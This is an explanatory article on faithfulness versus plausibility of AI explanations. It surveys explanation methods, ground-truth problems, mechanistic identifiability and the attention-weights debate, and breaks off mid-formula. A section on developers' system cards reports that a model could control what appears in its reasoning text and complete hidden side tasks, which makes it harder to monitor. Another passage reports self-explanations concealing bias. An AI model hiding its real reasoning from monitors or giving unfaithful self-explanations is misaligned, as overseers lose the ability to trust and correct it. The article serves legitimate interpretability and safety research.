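# Faithfulness and plausibility of explanations, and how they can be tested

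## What faithfulness and plausibility mean

Faithfulness and plausibility are two standards for judging explanations of what an AI model does. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The distinction matters most for neural networks, which compute their outputs from millions or billions of numerical weights that people can't directly read as reasons. Researchers have built hundreds of procedures for explaining such models, and users of language models now often ask the model why it gave an answer. Testing whether an explanation is faithful is much harder than testing whether it is plausible.

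Suppose a bank uses a neural network to screen loan applications, and the model refuses an applicant who has a modest salary and a car loan and who applied at 01:40. The bank has two explanations on file. One is that her debts are too high for her income, and the other is that she applied at 01:40. Suppose also, though a real bank could not simply look this up, that her debts and income made almost no difference to the output. It depended almost entirely on the hour, because late applications happened to go with missed repayments in the model's training data. The explanation about debt is then plausible but unfaithful, while the explanation about the hour is faithful but would seem absurd to most loan officers.

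An explanation can fully have one of these properties and entirely lack the other. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing models, gives an extreme example of each case. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If someone listed the factors a human expert would have considered and presented them as the model's reasons, the explanation would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. Lyu and colleagues also point out that an odd explanation may be a true account of a badly trained model or a false account of a sensible one. For example, a loan officer given the explanation "she applied at 01:40" can't tell which it is from its oddness alone.

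Real systems produce such cases too. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compared the considerations that language models cited in their explanations with those that affected their answers. It used counterfactual inputs, which are versions of a question altered to test whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. On a task about social bias, some explanations concealed the bias's influence. However, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility scores and its own measure of faithfulness. This is weak evidence of a general link because the sample was small and a language model, GPT-4o, rather than people, graded the plausibility.

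### Where the distinction comes from, and its other names

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separated "descriptive" explanations from "persuasive" ones. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that match to suit the reader. Herman gives the example of a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, that imitates a more complex model. A tree forty levels deep may imitate the model well but be too large for anyone to understand, and cutting it to ten levels makes it readable but less accurate. Herman worried about researchers grading explanations by asking people, because people tend to trust explanations that fit their expectations. Methods that produce such explanations then score well, get published, and become the pattern for later methods.

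On Herman's account, a persuasive explanation has by definition sacrificed some accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, dropped that assumption and treated faithfulness and plausibility as separate criteria that need separate evaluation. An explanation can then do well on both, as the one about debt would if the model had refused the loan because of debt. They objected that many papers confused the two or didn't specify which one was under study. They worried about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction.

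Definitions of plausibility still differ a little. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, quote a later formulation by Jacovi and Goldberg, in which a plausible explanation convinces a person of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful. Lyu and colleagues require it to be understandable as well as convincing. In the loan case, anyone can understand "she applied at 01:40", but few would accept it as a reason. Plausibility also depends on the audience, since a fraud analyst who has seen many night-time applications might find the same explanation entirely believable.

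Researchers use different names for largely the same two ideas. Faithfulness is also called fidelity, correctness, reliability or descriptive accuracy, and sometimes transparency or trustworthiness. Plausibility is also called persuasiveness, coherence or understandability. "Fidelity" is easy to misread because it also has a narrower meaning, which is how often an explanation that can itself make decisions agrees with the model's decisions. For example, if the bank's network refuses people who apply at night, and those people also tend to be in debt, a small decision tree could refuse nearly the same applicants by looking only at debt and income. The tree would have high fidelity in the narrow sense but would still misdescribe the network. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that papers across the field use the same term for different quantities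 and different terms for the same quantity.

### The forms an explanation takes

Researchers apply these standards to quite different objects. Using the loan:

- An *attribution* gives each part of the input a score for its importance to the output, often drawn as a heat map: hour of application 0.80, debts 0.05, income 0.03.
- A *rationale* is a subset of the input offered as the basis of the output: from the whole form, only "submitted 01:40".
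- A *written explanation* is in ordinary sentences and can go beyond the words of the input: "People who apply in the small hours repay less reliably."
- A *self-explanation* is a written explanation from the same model whose output it explains. If the bank's model were a language model, a clerk could ask it for its reasons and get back "I declined because the repayments would be too high."
- A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer: "Income 2,100 a month, existing repayments 640, new repayment 480. Too little margin. Decline."
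- A *text description of a neuron* concerns one component of the model, a neuron being one of the simple units that make up a neural network: "active for times between midnight and five."

Researchers also use these terms loosely. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls both attributions and rationales "highlight explanations" and uses "rationale" for free text. For Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, self-explanations include a model's chain of thought, the words it lists as important, and its claims about what would have changed the answer.

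The form of an explanation affects which quality is easier to achieve. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations people have written. It learns the style of a good explanation, but there is no guarantee that the content matches the model. Agarwal and colleagues make a similar argument about self-explanations. Language models learn first from human text and then from human ratings of their answers, and both stages favour text that people find reasonable. This gives a reason to expect plausibility, but it doesn't show how often faithfulness is missing.

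### Other requirements

Explanations have to meet demands besides these two. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, listed twelve properties of a good explanation and used them to classify 361 papers from computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They call faithfulness "correctness" and plausibility "coherence". Of the other ten properties, completeness, stability and simplicity are the most relevant to testing faithfulness.

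Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. Nauta and colleagues sum up correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) likens correctness to precision, the share of the stated reasons that are real, and completeness to recall, the share of the real reasons that are stated. If the applicant's postcode had also counted against her, the explanation "she applied at 01:40" would be correct but incomplete. Matton includes completeness in faithfulness, which she defines by the difference between the factors an explanation implies were influential and the factors that were, so leaving out a real reason counts against an explanation just as inventing one does. This seems the better definition for anyone worried about hidden bias, because a biased model's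 explanation may leave out the reason that matters.

Stability, which Nauta and colleagues call continuity, means that similar inputs get similar explanations. They require it only where the model's own response stays nearly the same. If the model treats applications at 23:58 and 00:02 quite differently, for example, a faithful explanation has to change at midnight too.

Simplicity conflicts with faithfulness more directly. Subhash and colleagues define simplicity by how much mental effort an explanation takes to understand, and they note that it is often in tension with describing the model accurately. An explanation that a person can use is an approximation that leaves things out. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg expect hardly any explanation to meet a strict yes-or-no standard of faithfulness, and they want it treated as a matter of degree. Subhash and colleagues also include a property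 that the other lists tend to miss, homogeneity, which is the degree to which explanations are equally good for different groups. A bank whose explanations were accurate for men but unreliable for women would have a fairness problem even if the average accuracy looked fine.

Researchers have measured plausibility more than faithfulness. Of the 312 papers in Nauta and colleagues' survey that introduced a new explanation method, a third offered only hand-picked examples as evidence. Those that measured something most often measured coherence and agreement with the model's outputs, and less often correctness.

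### Which uses need faithfulness

Sun lists usefulness as a third quality, alongside faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is useful if it helps a person reach a goal, such as making a better decision. It can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random meaningful words in the input when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the heat maps that highlight words more convincing, so they trust the model when it is right and make better decisions, even though every heat map misrepresents what the model relied on.

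For some purposes that would be unacceptable. An engineer debugging the bank's model who believes the explanation about debt will check the income data instead of the clock. An auditor is worse off, because the explanation may hide the very problem the audit is meant to find. Lyu and colleagues list credit prediction among the tasks where researchers have shown that an unfaithful explanation can hide a model's dependence on race or gender. An unfaithful explanation would also be unacceptable as a legal reason, including one a lender may owe to a refused applicant. The applicant has a practical interest in the truth too, because if she pays off the car and applies again at 01:40, she will be refused again.

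These people need slightly different things from a faithful explanation. Subhash and colleagues observe that a loan applicant needs a short list with no false entries, because she will act on it. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions can filter out false entries, so she cares more about not missing a real one. The needs of an auditor looking for discrimination are presumably closer to the scientist's.

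Agarwal and colleagues argue that faithfulness matters more in medicine, finance and law, and plausibility more in teaching and storytelling. In their medical example, a model predicts epilepsy and the explanation cites white blood cell counts, but the prediction really depends on the day of the week of the appointment. A doctor reassured by the explanation may act on the prediction without further checks. In their teaching example, a student who asks for the value of 5! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5) is helped most by 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model had simply memorised the answer. The multiplication explains the arithmetic and makes no claim about the model, which is enough for a student who has no reason to care how the model got 120. The same text would mislead someone trying to find out whether the model can multiply.

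### Judging an explanation, a method or a metric

"She applied at 01:40" is a single explanation, and the software that produced it is an explanation method, a procedure that produces explanations for a model's outputs. We can ask whether the single explanation is true of this refusal, or whether the method's explanations are faithful in general. Nauta and colleagues' notation distinguishes the method from the explanation: *f* is the model, *f(x)* its output for an input *x*, *e* the explanation method, and *e(f(x))* the explanation of that output.

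Whether a method is faithful in general and whether it is faithful in a particular case are separate questions, and the answer to one is poor evidence on the other. Software that attributed every refusal to the hour would be worthless as a method, even if it happened to be right about this applicant, and a method that is right nine times in ten may still be wrong about her. Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that the literature mostly refutes methods by counterexample, which shows that a method is not faithful everywhere but not where it might still be good enough. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a given region of similar inputs. A bank could then perhaps rely on the method for ordinary applications and distrust it for unusual ones.

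The metrics that researchers use to score explanations or methods also need to be tested. A metric's scores could be checked against ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of how the model reached its output, but nobody has that knowledge for most models. In a thesis on chains of thought, Sun instead tested metrics indirectly, by training language models to score better on one faithfulness metric and then measuring their scores on others. The gains did not consistently carry over, even between metrics that all work by altering the reasoning text. Sun concludes that the metrics capture different facets of faithfulness, since gains would be expected to carry over if they all measured the same quality. Alternatively, the training may have raised the score without improving what it was meant to measure. Either way, a claim that one model's explanations are more faithful than another's is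 hard to interpret without knowing which metric was used.

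## Why neither requirement has an accepted test

The lack of ground truth makes explanations as hard to check as metrics, and Jacovi and Goldberg based much of their advice on evaluation on this problem. Their argument has four premises:

1. There is no ground truth for an opaque model, so nobody can mark its explanations as right or wrong.
2. People can't supply the ground truth, because if they understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation.
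3. People's ratings of explanations, and labels that people mark by hand, therefore measure plausibility.
4. If users make better decisions with an explanation, that doesn't show that the explanation is faithful.

If this argument is right, researchers can't test faithfulness by asking people about an explanation or watching them use it. The argument is mostly right, but its premises about ground truth are too strong.

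### Whether ground truth is really missing

Nobody knows how a neural network reached its output, even though its developers can inspect every number in it. The bank from the loan example could store every step of the arithmetic that led to the refusal, but this complete record would consist of millions of multiplications, none of them labelled "debts" or "hour of application". The explanations use those terms, so the bank would still have nothing to compare them with. Jacovi and Goldberg add that nobody knows which of a model's decisions correspond to concepts people can understand.

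Researchers can still find out part of the truth. The bank could submit the same form again with 14:00 in place of 01:40. If the model now approved the loan, the hour made a difference, and an explanation on which the hour was irrelevant would be false. The bank could learn this without understanding the network, but it wouldn't learn everything. The hour may have mattered only in combination with the car loan, for example. Researchers can also build models whose reasoning they know in advance, although a method that works on those may not work on ordinary ones. So it is more accurate to say that nobody has a complete ground truth for an opaque model.

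### Why people's judgements measure plausibility

Suppose a loan officer has to judge whether the explanation "her debts are too high for her income" is faithful. She can't see what the network did with the debts, so she can only compare the explanation with her own idea of how to assess a loan, which is a judgement about plausibility. Expertise may not help much, since Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts were too ready to assume that explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers to keep human judgements of an explanation's quality out of faithfulness evaluation.

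People can sometimes understand one output without understanding the model well enough to do without explanations. An engineer might spend a week working out why the network refused one applicant, then check whether a one-second explanation method gives the same answer. The argument doesn't rule out this kind of check, because the engineer relies on her investigation of the model and not on how convincing she finds the explanation. But the check is slow, and doing it for one applicant gives little evidence about whether the method is right for others.

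Labels that people mark in advance have the same weakness as ratings. Loan officers could underline the entries that justify each of 500 refusals, and researchers could then score a method by how often it picks those entries. A method that correctly named the hour for the applicant who applied at 01:40 would score zero. Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that we need explanations of a model's mistakes as much as of its correct outputs. When the model is wrong, the officers' underlining justifies an answer that the model did not give.

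### Users who do better with a false explanation

The premise about user performance rests on the heat maps that Jacovi and Goldberg invented, which highlight random words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the user doesn't know any of the answers. If she accepts every answer the model gives, she gets 80 right. With the heat maps, she soon learns to accept answers with highlighted words and reverse those with highlighted punctuation, and she gets all 100 right, even though every heat map is false.

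The heat maps help because they reveal whether the answer is right. No real system could do this perfectly, since it would already have to know the correct answers. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any correlation between the explanations' plausibility and the model's accuracy will improve users' performance. Such a correlation could easily arise by accident. For example, a model may be more accurate on short, ordinary inputs, whose heat maps may also look more sensible.

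This seems to rule out treating better decisions as proof of faithfulness, but user performance may still be relevant in some tasks. For example, researchers can ask users to predict the model's outputs, including its mistakes, and success at that has more to do with the model. Even then, a user who already knew the right answers could use the invented heat maps to predict the outputs perfectly.

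### Models built to explain themselves

Another way to avoid the problem would be to design the model so that its explanation has to be true. In one such design for text, a selector picks some words from the input, and a predictor produces the output from those words alone. Researchers have generally accepted the selected words as a faithful rationale because the predictor received nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against this kind of reasoning, arguing that the claim that a model is interpretable by design needs the same testing as any other explanation.

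In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe how the design can go wrong. The selector might in effect work out the answer itself and encode it in the positions of the words it selects, taking them from the start of a film review for "positive" and from the end for "negative". The predictor could then produce the right output from the positions alone, but a user who saw the highlighted words would naturally think their meaning had mattered.

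Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this was possible in three existing models of this type by training another network to predict each model's output from the pattern of highlighting, without the words. On a set of film reviews, where guessing would get 50%, the new network's accuracy was 69% for one model and 54% for another. On news articles with four topics, where guessing would get 25%, it was between 35% and 42%. They note that this doesn't prove the models' own predictors used the pattern, because reviewers might tend to put praise and complaints in different places. But it shows that the design doesn't guarantee what people had assumed.

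They conclude that the faithfulness requirement is "vague and incomplete". The highlighted words were the predictor's only input, so the rationale was faithful by the usual standard, but it could still mislead everyone who read it. They propose "aligned faithfulness", which also requires the model's process to match what people take the explanation to mean. This would rule out the trick with positions, but it would make testing harder, because a tester would need to know both how the model works and how its users interpret the explanation.

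### Three assumptions behind existing tests

Researchers still publish tests of faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests. They presented the assumptions as a description of common practice and left their validity for later work to examine.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under one test based on this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Another test uses fidelity in the narrow sense, so a decision tree used to explain a model is unfaithful if its decisions differ from the model's.

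These tests depend on different halves of the assumption. Comparing the tree's decisions with the model's assumes only that the same reasoning leads to the same predictions, which is hard to dispute. Comparing two models assumes that the same predictions imply the same reasoning, which is often false. For example, two programs could give the same factorials for every number up to 20, one by multiplying and the other by looking them up in a table. A faithful method would explain the two programs differently, and the test would wrongly penalize the method for doing so.

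The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Stability tests rely on this assumption. Researchers change an input slightly, confirm that the output stays the same, and check that the explanation does too. Kindermans and colleagues did this by adding a constant to the input. But a model can reach the same output on similar inputs for different reasons. Suppose the bank's model applies a strict debt limit during the day and refuses everyone after midnight. If someone with large debts applies at 23:58, the model refuses her because of the debts, and if she sends the same form at 00:02, it refuses her because of the hour. A faithful explanation has to change between the two applications. The test is also hard to apply to text, because words can't be changed by small amounts and replacing a single word can reverse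 the meaning of a sentence.

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Attributions depend on it, since they give each part its own score. It also allows a simple test, in which we delete the highest-scoring parts and see whether the output changes, or delete the lowest-scoring parts and see whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg say they don't necessarily endorse this assumption, and cases where it fails are easy to find. The bank's model might refuse applicants whose postcode on the form differs from the one on their credit record. Neither postcode counts against the applicant by itself, so separate scores for the two can't describe the reason for the refusal. Or the model might refuse anyone who has missed a payment or applied after midnight. If an applicant has done both, deleting one changes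 nothing, even though each was enough for a refusal. Problems like these are one reason different deletion metrics can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

When an explanation method fails one of these tests, either the method is unfaithful or the assumption is false for that model, and the result doesn't show which.

### Whether strict faithfulness is possible

Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find, because every explanation is an approximation. A network can process an input in far more ways than there are short explanations, so many different processes must share the same explanation. Short explanations therefore leave things out, but they can still be true. For example, "The hour decided it" might be true of a thousand refusals that differ in their details. So the argument is convincing if a faithful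 explanation has to include every real reason, as Matton's definition requires, but much weaker if it only has to avoid false ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg want a graded scale of faithfulness but left defining it as a challenge to the field. Such a scale is a sensible aim, since a bank will always have to rely on imperfect explanations, but it doesn't solve the problem of ground truth. To call an explanation 70% faithful, a researcher would need to know what it is being compared with. Without that, they can only report how well it did on a particular test, and Sun's results are a reason not to generalise from one test to another.

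### Several accounts of the same network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to use a network's weights and internal values to work out which algorithm it runs. If they succeeded, their account might serve as the missing ground truth. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's standards lead to a single account. They called an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the standards. They tested this on networks small enough that they could search through the possible explanations one by one.

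Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which they trained to compute XOR. XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network can compute it from simpler logical steps in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and give 1 if either is true. An explanation has to identify which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

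Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they started from the network. They ran every circuit, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections, by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they then looked for all the ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps that fitted the neurons' values. They found 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

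In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the algorithm's intermediate steps. The neurons counted as a match only if changing their values affected the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding step would affect the algorithm's. This criterion is strict because it covers cause and effect inside the network as well as the final answer. They still found 159 matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

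Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first approach, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

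These results could mean that the standards are too weak. A circuit that computes XOR when run by itself may not be the part that the whole network relies on, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter standards should also require a causal reason for leaving out the rest. Or there may be no single right explanation, which they compare to the way the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics give the same predictions but describe the world differently. We can't tell from the experiment which interpretation of the results is correct. The totals probably exaggerate the conflict, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and a network might really contain two copies. But in other cases two different algorithms both fit, and choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one in these experiments.

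For some purposes, an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the model. All the rival accounts agree on the outputs, so an auditor who only wants to know whether the hour changes the bank's decision can find out without choosing between them. But she couldn't tell whether the network treats the hour as a sign of fraud or of poor budgeting. It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to language models, which are much larger and do much more complex tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that uncertainty, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

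### Whether plausibility is easier to measure

On one view, plausibility has none of these problems, because researchers can show people explanations and ask how convincing they are. Those answers are what the researchers want to know, so nothing inside the model is relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg take roughly this position when they say that human judgement measures plausibility.

The opposing view is that a user study measures how convincing certain people found an explanation under certain conditions, and that the conditions make a large difference. The audience matters, as with the fraud analyst, and so does the task. Someone with five seconds to approve or reject an output may accept an explanation that she would question if she had to defend it to a customer. People who think an output is wrong are also likely to find any explanation of it less convincing, so a study that uses only correct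 outputs could make a method's explanations seem more plausible than they would in use.

People may also disagree about what an explanation is meant to be. In their follow-up paper, Jacovi and Goldberg note that a user might take highlighted words as a summary the model made before deciding, or as an attempt to justify a decision it had already made. A highlight that leaves out half the evidence would be a poor summary but might be a good justification. If researchers don't tell participants which of these they are rating, the ratings mix the two.

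The usual ways to score plausibility all have flaws. When people rate how convincing an explanation is, say from 1 to 5, a high rating may only mean that the explanation was well written or that the person already agreed with the output. Some researchers save money by having a language model give the ratings, as in the study where GPT-4o graded plausibility, but someone would still have to show that people agree with the model's ratings.

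With overlap scores, people first highlight the words they consider important, and researchers then compare these with the words a method selects. The comparison usually combines two quantities: precision, the share of the method's words that people also highlighted, and recall, the share of people's words that the method found. Their harmonic mean is known as F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

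Scoring explanations by their overlap with the words people highlight can give a convincing explanation and a confusing one the same score. Suppose a model labels the review "The film was not funny and the plot dragged" negative, and people highlight "not", "funny" and "dragged". One method selects "not" and "funny", and another selects "funny" and "dragged". Both have a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so both get an F1 of 0.8. But "not funny" is a convincing reason for a negative label, while "funny, dragged" is a confusing one. Overlap scores also penalise a method for finding good reasons that people didn't highlight, and they can't be used directly on written explanations that go beyond the words of the input.

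Treating plausibility as a goal may also leave developers with explanations that persuade people and do little else. Herman raised this concern about methods that researchers select through human ratings. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example in which training has the same effect. A review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it's so short. A selector trained to pass on the words that people highlight could base its answer on "Iran" but pass on "disappointed", from which the predictor would reach the same answer. The explanation would then hide a prejudice, and would hide it better the more closely the selector copied people.

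Plausibility seems measurable in the sense that a study can establish how convincing a given group found some explanations for a given task, but its result doesn't establish how plausible a method's explanations are in general. Researchers haven't agreed on whom to ask, what to ask them or which outputs to include, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. They could solve this problem by agreeing on those choices, but agreement wouldn't supply the ground truth that tests of faithfulness lack.

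### Developers' statements on reasoning faithfulness

Some companies that build language models read their models' chains of thought to look for dangerous behaviour, so they have a practical interest in whether that reasoning is faithful. In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 report on the model's safety testing, Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of the model's reasoning. Its best earlier evaluations depended on subtle kinds of misbehaviour that recent models no longer regularly showed, so the results had stopped being meaningful.

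Anthropic nevertheless expected the model's reasoning to be faithful enough to be useful for safety, for two main reasons. The text was consistently legible and relevant, and reviewers who read many examples from late in training found none where it was clearly misleading about what the model did next. The first reason is closer to evidence of plausibility, since an invented justification can also be legible and relevant. The second is better evidence of faithfulness because it compares the text with the model's behaviour, but reviewers would notice a missing reason only if it led to behaviour that looked odd to them. Anthropic was also cautious in its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, which describes the reasoning that users can read as having an "uncertain degree" of faithfulness.

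The same difficulty came up with later models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that monitoring a chain of thought misses any reasoning that never appears in the text. It claims that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in their own reasoning text. Anthropic took this, along with the model's skill at completing hidden side tasks, as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. However, measuring how well a model can control its reasoning text doesn't show how often it gives its real reasons, which may still be most of the time.

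## What a necessary condition can show: the dispute over attention weights

Without ground truth, researchers can't compare an explanation with the correct one, but they can check whether it has a property that every faithful explanation must have. Such a property is called a necessary condition of faithfulness. An explanation without it is unfaithful, but an explanation with it may be unfaithful too. For example, "she applied at 01:40" can be faithful only if the bank's model received the time of the application. If an engineer finds that the model never received the time, the explanation is false. If the model did receive it, the explanation may be true, but the test can't confirm this, because any explanation that names an entry on the form would also pass, including the false one about her debts.

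### How much a pass is worth

A pass is worth more when fewer unfaithful methods pass. Suppose we give an explanation method a 50% chance of being faithful before we test it, and a faithful method passes 95% of the time, failing otherwise only through noise. If *u* is the proportion of unfaithful methods that pass, Bayes' rule gives:

P(faithful, given a pass) = 0.95 / (0.95 + *u*)

P(faithful, given a failure) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 1 − *u*)

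| Unfaithful methods that pass | Probability of faithfulness after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |

On the easier test, a pass raises the probability by only 4 points, while a failure lowers it by 30. This makes it a sanity check, a test that is informative mainly when failed. One example is randomising a model's weights and checking that its explanations change. The harder test is more informative whether passed or failed, though a sceptic who started at 10% would reach only 35% after a pass.

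Researchers seldom know *u*. They can measure how often random explanations pass, but those are probably the easiest unfaithful explanations to catch. Explanations that give sensible but wrong reasons, like the one about debt, may pass much more often.

### Three ways such a test goes wrong

P may not be necessary for faithfulness, in which case faithful methods will often fail the test, and a failure is only weak evidence against faithfulness. For example, if faithful methods pass 40% of the time and unfaithful ones 20%, a failure lowers the probability that a method is faithful from 50% to 43%. It is easy to mistake P for a necessary condition when P is something we would like an explanation to have, such as agreement with an expert.

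A test can also depend on a false side assumption. Suppose the engineer deletes the time from the applicant's form, and the model still refuses her. This is evidence that the hour didn't matter only if the deletion had no other effect on the output. If the model refuses every incomplete form, the deletion itself causes a refusal, and the hour may still explain the original one.

Finally, almost every explanation may pass the test. The engineer's check that the time reached the model has this problem, since any explanation that cites only entries on the form would pass.

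The best-known argument about whether a condition is really necessary began in 2019 and concerned attention weights.

### What attention weights are

The models in the original dispute were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. For each word *t*, the network computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, *h*<sub>t</sub>, which reflects the word and its context. An attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight, α<sub>t</sub>. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The model computes a weighted average of the hidden states and produces its output from that average alone:

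average = α<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>T</sub>*h*<sub>T</sub>

Many researchers had treated attention weights as an attribution, because the weights require no extra computation and a heat map of them often looks sensible. One of the two researchers who then argued against this practice had also used the weights this way.

### Jain and Wallace's tests

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two conditions they thought a faithful attention map should meet. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different output. They trained recurrent networks that read text in both directions (BiLSTMs) on seven classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, as well as two question-answering datasets and one in which the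 model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

For the first condition, they compared attention with two other rankings of the words. One was based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word's input, and the other on how much the output changed when each word was deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 for posts about baseball to 0.47 for patients without diabetes. In a simpler model that encoded each word separately, the average ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

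Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network was the problem, because its hidden state for one word may contain information from the whole text. A high weight at the position of "waste" is therefore not necessarily a high weight on the word "waste". Anyone who draws the weights as a heat map over words assumes that each weight applies to the word at its position, which may be false.

For the second condition, they kept the trained model and its hidden states but replaced the attention weights. In the permutation test, they shuffled the weights 100 times for each input and recorded the median change in the output. In a negative review that called a film "a waste of time", the model gave "waste" a high weight, but shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In all the datasets, they found inputs where a few words had most of the weight but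 shuffling made little difference.

In the adversarial test, Jain and Wallace searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69 if they put all their weight on different words. For many inputs, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01.

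The main exception was patients with diabetes, for whom changing the weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace thought this was because a few words in those summaries, when present, indicated the diagnosis very reliably.

They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the output, so showing a user either heat map would be misleading. This assumes that the same output should not have two very different explanations, an assumption Wiegreffe and Pinter later called exclusivity.

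Exclusivity isn't always a necessary condition of faithfulness. The applicant who had missed a payment and applied after midnight could have been refused for either reason. If the model checks the clock first and stops there, "she applied after midnight" is a faithful explanation, even though the model would still refuse her if we forced it to use only the missed payment. That experiment does refute the stronger claim that she would have got the loan if the model had ignored the clock. So whether exclusivity is necessary depends on what people take the heat map to mean. Many people probably take a bright "waste" to mean that the model needed that word, and for them Jain and Wallace's result is a correction.

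Jain and Wallace acknowledged part of this. They wrote that their search might be finding other plausible explanations, and that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found. They also said that gradients and deletion are not ground truth.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on correlation but objected to the replaced weights. A model learns its attention layer together with its other layers, so replacing its weights with outside ones breaks the connection that made attention seem informative. Jain and Wallace also searched for replacement weights separately for each input, and never showed that any trained model would produce such weights across a whole dataset. The search had a lot of freedom, since an average film review in their data had 179 words, which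 meant 179 weights to adjust and only one number to keep the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention provides *an* explanation, and that the existence of another doesn't make it false.

They then ran four experiments on the binary classification tasks, using the same kind of model.

The first experiment tested whether the models needed attention at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained versions in which every word had the same attention weight and compared their F1 scores with those of ordinary models. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task and from 0.938 to 0.899 on a similar task about anaemia. On two news datasets it hardly changed (0.964 to 0.960 and 0.942 to 0.934). They dropped the news datasets from the later experiments because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The news result partly supports Jain and Wallace, since users would have learned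 very little from a heat map for those models. But it also means that changing the attention weights in those models was not a fair test of attention elsewhere.

The second experiment measured how much attention varies by chance, using eight models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The models' attention was similar on single sentences from film reviews but varied a lot on patients without diabetes. This variation makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those patients.

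In the third, they trained an adversary, a complete model that had to imitate the original's outputs while attending to different words. For each input, training minimised

difference in outputs − λ × difference in attention

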